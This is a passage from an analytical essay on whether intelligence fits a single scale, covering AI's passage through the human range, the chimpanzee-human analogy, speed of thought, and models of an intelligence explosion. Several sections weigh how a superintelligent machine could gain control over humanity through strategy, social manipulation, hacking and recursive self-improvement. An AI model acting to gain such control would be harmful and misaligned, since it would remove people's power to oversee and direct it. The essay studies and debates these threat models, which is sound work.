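AI therefore took just under five years to get from the level of a primary school child to solving a problem that generations of mathematicians could not. That is about a tenth of the time it took in chess. Progress was especially fast towards the end. Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician at Northwestern University, recalls in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) that only a year earlier AI had been making things up "all the time". Measured from the models that Yudkowsky mentioned, the change took a little over two years. This evidence supports his view better than the evidence available in 2025 did, although even two years is not instantaneous.

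Understanding AI ranks OpenAI's announcement with Deep Blue's victory in 1997 and the success of the image program AlexNet in 2012. According to AI Impacts, Deep Blue came late in AI's passage through the human range in chess, nine years before it ended, while AlexNet began the passage in ImageNet. So we may learn little from a milestone about how much of the human range remains.

Some mathematicians think AI still has a good deal left to achieve. Benjamin Antieau, also at Northwestern, expressed awe at the result but noted that the AI had followed a programme that other mathematicians had developed over many years. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said that AI had not yet shown the "leaps of creativity" that produce new mathematics. Einstein is famous for such leaps, so an AI might be at the top of the human range for solving problems posed by others but lower in the range for creativity. Steven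 Strogatz of Cornell, however, thought that AI could easily solve the questions mathematicians find interesting if it were put to work on them.

It is also unclear whether a single agent or only the group of 10,000 reached outstanding human performance. If all the agents had worked throughout, they would have put in 880,000 hours, which is 440 years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort. The intelligence line puts a single person, Einstein, next to a single machine. A fair comparison for 10,000 agents might be a large university department, and a single agent working alone might belong much further to the left on the line.

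Kruer argues that pure mathematics is the best possible case for AI, because the theorem to be proved is stated exactly and software can check the proof. A company that wants a better product cannot define its goal that exactly or check the result with software. This is a strong reason not to expect AI to pass from weak to outstanding human performance in five years in every field. However, chess has equally exact rules and took ten times as long, so clear goals cannot fully explain the speed of progress in mathematics. Computers were far slower in the early decades of computer chess, and programmers had to write much of the chess knowledge into their programs by hand.

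### What a crossing time measures

A crossing time depends on two quantities:

crossing time = width of the human range ÷ speed of progress.

We can observe how long AI takes to cross the range of human performance, but to work out how wide that range is, we also need to measure the speed of AI progress in the same units. In chess, we can use Elo ratings. Most tasks have no agreed unit, so a short crossing may mean either that humans are close together in ability or that engineers were making rapid progress.

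Whether progress on ImageNet sped up or slowed down at human level depends on how it is measured. The best program's error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 15.3 per cent in 2012, when it entered the human range, and to 4.5 per cent in 2015. The annual fall shrank from 6.5 percentage points before 2012 to 3.6 afterwards, but the share of remaining errors eliminated each year rose from 26 to 34 per cent.

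The dates when AI passed the best humans at different tasks are better evidence about whether a single scale exists than the time it took to go from weak to outstanding performance. If one number determined how well any mind did at every task, and humans occupied one short stretch of that scale, a machine would enter and leave the human range at about the same time in every task. Instead, computers passed the best humans at arithmetic in the 1940s, at chess in 2006 and at Go in 2017. Performance is also uneven within single systems that have many skills. The language models of late 2026 can do advanced mathematics but fail to get laundry into a washing machine. A defender of the single scale could attribute the earlier gaps to separate programs with narrow skills, but that doesn't explain uneven performance within one system.

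One could still give each model a single number and let the human range fall at a different place for each task, low for arithmetic and high for laundry. Epoch AI's index treats benchmarks similarly. Such a scale can rank models and help forecast which task they will master next. But the village idiot and Einstein would no longer each have a single place on it, because both would be below the models in arithmetic and above them in laundry.

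Apart from tasks like arithmetic, which computers mastered as soon as they could do them at all, every task in this record took AI at least about two years to go from weak to outstanding human performance. Recent transitions were much shorter than older ones. This suggests that someone planning for AI to take over a job should allow a few years between the first useful system and one that beats the best professionals, but not count on decades. AI Impacts warns that past transitions are a poorer guide if future progress comes about in a substantially different way, such as through AI that improves itself.

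## Does the gap between chimpanzees and humans tell us about superintelligence?

Yudkowsky conceded that AI had taken longer than he expected to cross the human range, but he still believed there was a vast space above Einstein on the intelligence scale. That space matters only if the extra intelligence would let a mind do a great deal more. The usual evidence that it would is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. The two species shared an ancestor about six million years ago and have similar brains, yet the survival of chimpanzees now depends on human decisions. Our survival may one day depend on machines in the same way.

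Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make this argument without relying on the intelligence line. On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they deny that intelligence is "a simple scalar quantity". They also accept that more hardware may not always make a smarter machine, that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But they argue that humans far outclass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not a scalar either, and that a machine could likewise outclass us despite having limitations.

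The gap between chimpanzees and humans is one example, which is enough to show that one kind of mind can gain a decisive advantage over another. Whether we should expect this to happen again depends on what caused it the first time.

### Leopards and elephants

If greater intelligence generally brought control over other animals, clever animals besides humans should have some of it. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, points out that chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which kill them fairly often. Its author knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a region controls the rest. The author infers that humans crossed a threshold that other animals have not, and leaves open whether there is another above us.

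Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raises a related doubt in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular power. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He also asks what happens if a superintelligence is to us only as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a man is to a mouse, as Bostrom expects.

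Comparisons of brain size support Davis's view. An elephant's brain weighs more than 10,000 times as much as a mouse's and has about 400 times as many neurons in its cortex, but elephants do not control mice. A human brain has only about four times the mass of a chimpanzee's and two and a half times as many cortical neurons, yet humans have a great deal of control over chimpanzees. Control seems to depend on whether the extra brain makes possible something that decides contests between species, such as making weapons or storing food, more than on how much extra brain there is.

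### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compares two explanations of what humans gained over other apes. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, our larger brains make us better at every kind of thinking. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, we are born with special skills for communicating with other people and learning from them, and we use these skills to acquire most of our other abilities.

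The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who were too young to have had any schooling. The children should have had a similar lead on all the tasks if the general intelligence hypothesis is right, but a lead mainly on the social tasks if the cultural hypothesis is right. The table gives the percentage of correct responses, overall and on some of the tasks.

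| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tracking a hidden reward as it changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
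| Pointing to a cup to get a reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks. The chimpanzees were far better with the stick, though each participant had only one try at it. Neither species did better on every task. The children's biggest lead by far was in learning from a demonstration.

Tomasello and Moll (2010) conclude that the difference between humans and apes is not simply "more cerebral horsepower". They also mention that the scores showed no *g* factor, but this is weaker evidence than the children's uneven lead, since *g* concerns differences within a species.

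Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may instead have a general gift for understanding causes they cannot see, including other people's intentions. The children also did better on physical tasks that involved working out a hidden cause, such as what was making a noise. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children had much more of their development ahead of them. Human adults would surely do better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but we cannot tell from the experiment how much of that later improvement comes from culture and how much from a brain that is still maturing. Finding out would require raising children without any culture, which would be unethical.

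Learning from others can have a much bigger effect than its place among 16 tasks suggests. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay about how suddenly AI might improve, describes research by Lewis and Laland on how reliably animals would have to copy each other for culture to build up. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the first failure comes, on average, at learner number

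1 / (1 − *p*).

If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying an invention correctly, the first failure comes, on average, at the tenth learner. At 95 per cent it comes at the twentieth, and at 99 per cent at the hundredth. A species that gets slightly better at copying may therefore keep its inventions long enough to improve on them. This could explain why a modest change in the brain led to an enormous change in power, while the much larger change between mouse and elephant did not.

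### A step from none to some

If culture made the difference between chimpanzees and humans, comparing the two may be a poor guide to machines. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), argues that humans gained two abilities that chimpanzees lack entirely. We have a symbolic language in which we can write down physics, and we improve on our ancestors' inventions from one generation to the next. A superintelligence could refine our physics or harvest more energy than we do, but Vinding thinks it could not repeat the step from having no science to having some.

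He adds that most of this happened long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn mathematics as we have, but nobody around them could teach it. The improvement came largely from people exchanging ideas and building tools that helped them find more ideas. Vinding therefore doubts that giving one machine a better "brain" would suddenly put it far ahead of everyone else.

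David Chapman, quoted in the discussion of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, goes further and writes that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. This is an exaggeration, since people had reached every continent except Antarctica before they took up farming, while chimpanzees remained in Africa. A participant in the same discussion notes that early members of our species already depended on cooking and grinding food, which they had to learn from each other. But Chapman's main point holds. A physicist alone in the wilderness probably couldn't make bronze, and might not survive without help from people who knew how to live there.

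The weak part of Vinding's argument is the step from "this cannot happen again" to "nothing like it can happen". Machines may gain other abilities that humans lack entirely. For example, a company can copy a trained AI in minutes with practically no errors, so *p* in the formula above is almost exactly 1. Nobody can copy a trained surgeon, and training a new one takes decades. An AI can also start by learning from our culture instead of building one from nothing. According to the forum post, machines will probably be much better than us at accumulating knowledge, but it is not obvious that this matters as much as the difference between accumulating knowledge and not accumulating it. Nobody has good evidence on whether it does.

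Vinding also argues that we would understand a superintelligence far better than chimpanzees understand us. He quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who imagines a computer that uses all the energy a star puts out. We can work out from physics how much such a machine could compute, and that the speed of light would delay its messages to other stars. A chimpanzee knows nothing comparable about us. This is a good answer to people who think nothing can be known about a superintelligence, but it is less reassuring about control, because programmers can understand very well how a chess program works and still lose to it.

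### What evolution was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that human abilities grew abruptly but denies that AI abilities must do the same. In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, he argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at all three.

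Similarly, if breeders select sheepdogs for their coats for centuries and then start selecting for herding, the dogs will quickly get better at herding, because the easy improvements are still available. AI companies, by contrast, have been selecting for usefulness all along. Christiano therefore expects AI's usefulness to rise fairly steadily, rather than stay as low as a chimpanzee's for a long time and then jump. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* likewise attributes the human leap to causes specific to evolution.

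*Continuing the takeoffs debate* replies that engineers overlook things too. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks, now the basis of nearly all advanced AI, for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. Someone who had seen only chimpanzees might not have predicted how much they could gain from culture. The essay gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. These are rough guesses, and "every" is a demanding standard, because engineers could miss some improvements and still avoid a sudden leap.

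So far, AI progress has fit Christiano's view better than Bostrom's. In Bostrom's timeline, AI spends years at the level of a chimpanzee, but no such stage occurred. The language models of 2023 and 2024 were much weaker than today's, but people already used them to write and program. However, Christiano's argument is about how suddenly a gap would open, and in it he says little about how wide the gap could become. He expects AI to improve steadily, but much faster than most forecasters expect.

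### Are human minds already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, gives a more basic reason to reject the analogy. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch rejects this possibility in a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. Like Hassabis, he holds that a brain can run any program given enough time and memory, and he adds that we can extend both with pencils and computers. Anything we could never understand even with such help would be inexplicable, and Deutsch regards believing in such things as an appeal to the supernatural.

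In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that an AI may think faster or remember more than we do, but that we could use the same technology to catch up. He even expects that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the intricate changes to its neurons, though he thinks it would be highly immoral to try.

Patel asks whether the village idiot could have invented the theory of quantum computing. He cites a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answers that, brain damage aside, such people lack knowledge and interest. He compares both to software and says people could acquire them if their circumstances changed. Patel objects that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, and Deutsch suggests that some unknown factor in how adults treat them might be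 responsible. That explanation is possible but strained. Even if he is right, people with universal minds differ enormously, often for life, in what they can do.

Speed alone could produce a decisive gap between two universal minds. Suppose a chess program performs a billion simple operations before each move, which takes it one second. A person who knew the program could do the same operations with a pencil and find the same moves. But at one operation a second, each move would take almost 32 years, so the person would lose every game on time.

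Sometimes more speed is not enough to solve a problem. Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible trips. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe, and one a million times faster would still need 140 million years. But programmers have found methods that avoid checking every trip and can handle thousands of cities. Deutsch would point out that if a machine discovered such a method, we could learn it from the machine. In a contest, though, the machine might use the method before we learned it.

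Memory can matter in a similar way. A participant in the forum discussion imagines going back to kindergarten to explain to a child how an area of advanced mathematics applies to semiconductors. The child could learn to carry out each step but wouldn't know what the steps were for. After years of study the child would understand, so the example does not refute Deutsch, but it does show that someone who could eventually understand something may not understand it when it matters.

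Deutsch's best answer is that we could add the machine's speed and memory to our own minds. Patel doubts this would be easy. Today we can put a fast computer on a desk, but we cannot connect it to our thinking the way one part of the brain connects to another. A grandmaster who copies a chess program's moves plays as well as the program but contributes nothing to the game.

So if Deutsch is right about universality, there can be no permanent gap between what humans and machines can understand, but there could still be a decisive gap in how much they can get done in a given time. Universality also gives no reason to expect machines to stay behind us. In the same book, Deutsch wrote that making chatbots better at imitating humans would not lead to real AI. More recently, he said that an AI would convince him it had general intelligence if it solved the problem of quantum gravity and explained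 why it chose the problem and how it found the answer, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

### Does running faster only save time?

Davis makes much the same point about speed without relying on a theory of universal minds. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can do anything B can, given ten times as long. So he rejects Bostrom's suggestion that making a human-level machine bigger and faster would be enough to create a superintelligence.

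MIRI replied in February 2015 that saving time is the sort of ability that worries Bostrom. Bostrom had argued that a machine could in principle think a million times faster than a brain, because light travels over a million times faster than nerve signals and transistors switch over a million times faster than neurons fire. A community of artificial scientists running at that speed would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, 2,700 years in a day and 250,000 years in three months. MIRI compares this to sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, and that person might well come to dominate the age.

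The comparison with the past works better against Vinding's argument than against Davis's. People a thousand years ago had language and improved on their ancestors' tools, so the traveller's advantage over them would be only a difference of degree, but it could still be decisive. The millionfold figure is a weak forecast because it compares the parts of a computer with the parts of a brain, and a machine may need a vast number of transistor operations to do the work of one neuron. But even a machine that thought only a few hundred times faster than we do would do about a year of thinking each day.

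MIRI also answers the elephant objection, arguing that the gaps Bostrom describes are much larger than the one between elephants and mice, and that evolution could not easily have produced them, so we can learn little from their absence in nature. The size of the gap cannot be a sufficient answer, since a brain 10,000 times heavier gave elephants no control over mice. It matters more that the artificial scientists would have more of the ability to invent things, which gave humans control over other animals, whereas brain weight alone never gave any animal much control over others.

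### Einstein a thousand times faster

Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, used speed to show that superintelligence is at least a coherent idea, without having to say how intelligent any mind is. He imagined a computer that simulates Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. (Einstein took about ten years to get from one to the other, and a thousandth of that is under four days.) Aaronson then added simulations of von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, all able to talk to each other, and asked whether ordinary humans would have much left to do.

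Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas. Einstein's remedy for world affairs, for instance, was a world government, and Pinker did not consider a machine superintelligent for making such proposals in seconds. He also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so speed alone hardly helps to find the right one. If each extra bit of length doubles the number of theories, a machine that runs a thousand times faster can search theories only about ten bits longer in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Aaronson answered that the simulation would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed.

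Davis imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and evolution. If he ran a thousand times faster, he would presumably write thousands of mediocre papers. Davis granted that a faster Einstein might have produced general relativity within a week, but saw no reason to be confident about what would come after.

In *Einstein-Years*, the physicist who writes the blog 4 gravitons points out that Einstein lived for 76 years and spent the last few decades on a unified theory that led nowhere. The physicist attributes this to Einstein's background and interests rather than his age. They suited certain problems, but after he had solved those, they led him somewhere unproductive, so a thousand more years of Einstein might have yielded little. A simulated community of physicists would not have this weakness, because new geniuses would appear as the problems changed, and the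 physicist thinks this is enough to rescue Aaronson's argument.

### Waiting for experiments

Pinker's strongest objection is that the world sets the pace of science. However fast scientists think, somebody has to build the particle accelerators and run the clinical trials. If scientists spend a share *f* of their time thinking and the rest waiting for results, thinking *s* times faster speeds up their science by a factor of

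1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

If researchers spend half their time thinking, speeding up their thinking a thousandfold only doubles the pace of discovery. If they spend 90 per cent of it thinking, the pace rises almost tenfold, and a millionfold speed-up would add almost nothing more. MIRI accepts that needing large experiments could slow a fast machine's progress, and notes that this would make the machine easier for humans to monitor.

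The formula assumes that a faster thinker needs just as many experiments as a slower one, which may be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that a sufficiently clever reasoner can learn more from existing data. They say general relativity waited eight years for a test on new data without holding up progress. The wait was under four years, from Einstein's final equations in November 1915 to the solar eclipse of May 1919. Eight years before the eclipse, Einstein had predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. But this supports their argument, because he corrected the figure by improving his theory before anyone had measured the bending. The theory also explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than 50 years, so he had old data to check it against.

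Mateus Araújo, commenting on Aaronson's blog, suggests that a superintelligence could have found special relativity in 1862, 43 years before Einstein, because the necessary theories of motion and electromagnetism already existed. But people choose relativity as an example because pure thought worked so well there. Einstein's later attempt to find a unified theory by pure thought failed.

The value of speed therefore depends on the field. Economist Writing Every Day's *Will LLMs get us the Missing Data for Solving Physics?* (2025) reports a forecast that AI will speed up mathematics, but that clinical trials will slow it down in medicine and the need for better instruments may slow it down in physics. The Navier–Stokes result fits the forecast for mathematics, though OpenAI saved time there largely by using many agents at once. Writing software and planning a campaign also need few new instruments,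 so fast machines could gain a large lead over people in those tasks even if their medical research had to wait for clinical trials.

### What needs a common scale

Taken literally, the common claim that AI will be to us as we are to chimpanzees compares the sizes of two gaps, so it needs at least an interval scale that covers all three minds. There is no such scale for intelligence in general, but Elo ratings provide one for chess, and Vinding uses them to argue that the human range is wide. He puts a beginner at about 300, Carlsen's record at 2,882 and the best possible player at around 3,600. On these figures, the gap between Carlsen and the best possible player is less than a third of the gap between Carlsen and a beginner. But by the Elo formula, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against the best possible player. Since a player can lose almost every game to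 someone only a little further along the scale, a machine could beat us almost every time without being as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

Predicting when the gap will open also requires a common scale. Anyone who argues that a small change turned an ape into a human, so another small change will turn a human-level machine into a superintelligence, is assuming that evolution and engineers move along the same scale and that the same steps are easy for both. Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

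Machines could control our future, as we control that of chimpanzees, if they had a large advantage in the abilities that determine who controls what happens. This argument doesn't require a common scale of intelligence. MIRI lists the abilities that Bostrom considers most important: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Chimpanzees are much stronger than we are for their size and climb better, but neither advantage has helped them keep their forests. Similarly, a machine might be just as dangerous even if it couldn't paint or tell a good joke.

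Some weaknesses would matter, though. Humans never needed chimpanzees to feed them, whereas today's AI depends on people to build its chips and run its power stations, and still struggles with much physical work. A machine far ahead of people in research and hacking would still have to learn to do that work or get people to keep doing it.

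## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion need a single scale?

Many people who expect machines to pull far ahead of us think it will happen through an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised process in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. One can argue that machines could keep improving each other without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity, although the name suggests it is. Arguing that the improvement would accelerate requires a measure of something, but it can be as narrow as programming ability or the pace of research.

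### Good's machine and its successors

Good made the argument in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Such a machine would surpass every human at every intellectual activity, including design, so it could design better machines than we can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else as long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

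Good does not mention a score, but he only assumes a machine that surpasses any one person, and advanced AI is the work of thousands of engineers, who use chip factories and each other's software. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. A machine could be more intelligent than any engineer in the industry and still make slower progress than the whole industry, unless its owners ran many copies of it.

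Good's argument also needs a premise about the size of each improvement. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls it the proportionality thesis: whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent machines rises in proportion. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, then after 100 generations the latest machine is almost 14,000 times as good as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, every machine is still better than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. The order of the machines is the same in both cases, so an ordinal scale can't distinguish an explosion from improvement that levels off.

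Chalmers admits that his version of Good's argument assumes a measure of intelligence that applies to all systems. He adds that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first.

One kind of explosion avoids this problem because it involves only speed, which engineers can measure in operations per second without any view about what intelligence is. In 1996 Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that AIs running on those computers do the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years. Physical limits would stop the process before then, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the estimate.

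### Bostrom's growth equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom summarised the process in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It comes from the AI itself, the team building it and the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Intelligence therefore rises quickly if a lot of skilled effort goes into raising it, if it is easy to raise, or both.

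In the simplest case, recalcitrance is a constant, *k*, and the AI does all the design work, with a power equal to its own intelligence, *I*. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*,

which has the solution *I* = *A*e^(*t*/*k*), where *A* is the intelligence at the start. This is ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest, and intelligence doubles every 0.69*k*. If *k* is 26 months, the doubling time is 18 months.

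Bostrom also considers a case in which improvement gets easier as the AI gets better, so that recalcitrance is 1/*I*. At first people supply a constant effort, *c*, and intelligence doubles every 18 months. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI contributes as much effort as the people do. From then on,

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

If *x* is the AI's intelligence as a multiple of its level at the crossover, the solution is

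*t* = 18 × log₂(2*x*/(1 + *x*)) months.

As *x* grows without limit, the fraction approaches 2 and its logarithm approaches 1, so intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. The table compares the two cases.

| Growth in intelligence | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 18 months | 7.5 months |
| 10-fold | 5 years | 15.5 months |
| 100-fold | 10 years | 17.7 months |
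| 1,000-fold | 15 years | 17.97 months |
| Infinite | never | 18 months |

Bostrom wrote that the cases were for illustration, that physical limits would end the growth before anything became infinite, and that the equation was only qualitative until someone specified how to quantify intelligence, effort and recalcitrance. He thought the transition from human level to superintelligence was more likely to take minutes, days or a few years than decades, but he did not rule out decades.

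His caution about quantities was justified, because the shape of the curve depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential growth in the middle column becomes a straight line. Well after the crossover, *c* hardly matters and the growth in the last column is close to d*I*/d*t* = *I*². This too becomes a straight line on the scale −1/*I*, one of the three that gave such different pictures of Alexander's invented scores. Changing the scale makes the explosion look like steady progress, but it doesn't change the date when the AI can first design a better chip.

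Elsewhere in the same chapter, where Bostrom reprints Yudkowsky's diagram, his forecast depends more directly on the intelligence line. According to the caption, building a machine as smart as the village idiot will "almost certainly" take longer than improving it until it is much smarter than any human. As Grace showed with the rocket cars, this claim does not follow from the similarity of human brains.

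Bostrom also had reasons to expect low recalcitrance that don't involve the line. He imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed, and masters the Library of Congress within weeks. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* replied that AI had probably already used up such easy gains from existing text and hardware, and that each could happen only once. The history of language models supports this reply. The models were trained on much of the internet while they were still far below human level at most work, so training on it later won't give them a sudden boost.

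### Would many abilities slow the explosion?

Davis objected that Bostrom's argument depends on treating intelligence as a single quantity, though he expected Bostrom to call this a simplification. Without that assumption, Davis argued, there is much less reason to expect a quick transition from human to superhuman intelligence. He also gave a reason to expect the last stretch to be slow. We know less about the thinking that made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking all people share, because Einstein's kind is much rarer.

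The forum post *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* agrees that Bostrom should have considered models with several dimensions. It suggests reading his equation as a vector equation, in which each ability has its own recalcitrance and grows at its own rate. It argues that a fast transition would still be likely unless all the abilities that matter for improving AI ran into obstacles.

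That exception may be broader than the post suggests, depending on how the abilities combine. Suppose an AI researcher needs to write code and choose good experiments. If research output is the sum of the two skills, rapid growth in coding skill is enough to raise it indefinitely. But if the weaker skill limits output, a single obstacle to choosing better experiments is enough to stall output once coding is the stronger skill, however much coding improves.

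MIRI replied that Bostrom's position never presupposes a single number. It added that the argument doesn't turn on whether more intelligence always brings correspondingly more power, and proposed five core questions instead:

1. Will the first superintelligent AI come from AI systems that improve themselves?
2. If so, how much of the improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that helps to improve itself?
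3. Will gains in that ability come faster and faster, or will progress repeatedly stall?
4. If they do come faster and faster, will the AI's other important abilities improve too, or lag far behind?
5. How long will the whole process take: decades, months or hours?

These are better questions than "how fast will intelligence grow?", because researchers could find evidence on each of them separately. But on this version of the argument, a quick transition requires favourable answers to several questions at once. If, for illustration, someone gives each of the first four an 80 per cent chance of a favourable answer, assuming favourable answers to the ones before, the chance of all four is 41 per cent. MIRI shows that the argument doesn't need a single number, but Davis is right that it is less certain without one.

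MIRI defends vague quantities with the example of a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago, shortly after the invention of writing. The merchant notices that good ideas lead to more good ideas and that writing preserves them. He concludes that "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster and that life could improve enormously. He is right, even though there is no actual number for a society's knowledge level. But he can't tell whether this will take 50 years or 5,000. The example supports using a vague quantity to predict the direction of change, but Davis's complaint was about predicting its speed.

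### Programming ability instead of intelligence

Chalmers had already reformulated the argument without the concept of intelligence, and MIRI finds his version more plausible than Bostrom's. It involves two kinds of ability, G and H. G, for which his example is programming, is unrelated to the *g* of human intelligence tests. It is self-amplifying, meaning that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G. H is any other ability we care about, such as doing science or waging war, that rises along with G.

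The argument's first premise is then that we can create systems that are better than us at G, and that each of these can create a system that is better still by at least the same proportion. The second is that any level of H will appear once G is high enough. Chalmers concludes that G and H will both explode unless something stops the systems from using their abilities, such as a war or a decision not to build the next generation. He thinks such a decision is the most likely obstacle.

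If programming ability grows by 50 per cent a generation, after ten generations it will have grown by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. How much another ability changes over that time depends on how closely it follows programming ability.

| How the other ability depends on programming ability | Growth after 10 generations | Generations needed for 100-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to it | 58-fold | 12 |
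| Grows as its square root | 7.6-fold | 23 |
| Grows as its tenth root | 1.5-fold | 114 |

All three abilities satisfy Chalmers's premise, because a large enough increase in programming ability raises each of them to any level. But the ability in the last row grows 100-fold only if programming ability grows by a factor of 10²⁰. An ability with a ceiling, such as playing noughts and crosses, doesn't satisfy the premise. The argument therefore depends heavily on how strong the correlation is, as well as on whether it exists.

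Chalmers makes the premise easier to satisfy in two ways. The correlation only has to hold for one type of system that we know how to build, and G doesn't have to lead to H directly, as long as it leads to the ability to create systems that have H. AlphaGo's programmers couldn't have beaten Lee Sedol at Go, but they could write a program that did. Similarly, an AI that is good only at programming might write other programs that are good at chemistry or strategy. This indirect route helps most where a computer can generate its own training data, as in Go, and less where a designer needs results from hospitals or factories.

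Evidence about the correlation from today's language models is mixed. Their benchmark scores rise together, but GPT-6 Astra became much better at controlling a robot from one version to the next without improving at Epoch's office work.

This version of the argument does not require a machine to reach the human level overall. Chalmers points out that a system far below that level could start the process if it could improve itself. An AI might be unable to load a dishwasher and still be excellent at designing AI, so the explosion could begin before any AI reaches the level of a village idiot on the intelligence line.

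Chalmers's definition still needs some scale, because it compares ratios and so depends on what "50 per cent better at programming" means. A programmer might produce 50 per cent more working code in a day, or solve 50 per cent more of a set of hard problems, and the two measures could give different growth rates. Measuring programming ability is the same kind of problem as measuring intelligence, but a smaller one, since employers compare programmers all the time.

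### Do improvements get harder to find?

Whichever ability grows, how fast it grows depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky describes an intelligence explosion as growth from "cognitive reinvestment", as when a business puts its profits into expansion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the returns on this reinvestment will fall. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea, so his criticism applies even if intelligence does fit on a single line.

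Thorstad thinks that a claim of sustained growth at an accelerating rate is extraordinary and so requires extraordinary evidence. A famous 1960 model of accelerating population growth implied an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations now expects the population to level off.

He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips also became harder to improve. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as at the start.

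Thorstad uses this last figure against Bostrom, who had cited the steady improvement of computers as a sign that recalcitrance falls. Thorstad is right that the effort behind that improvement was not constant. Bostrom had acknowledged this in an endnote and guessed that progress in software might make up the difference. But the 18-fold increase is in effort per doubling, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per unit gained. At one doubling every two years, a chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so each doubling in 2014 also added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of roughly 165,000.

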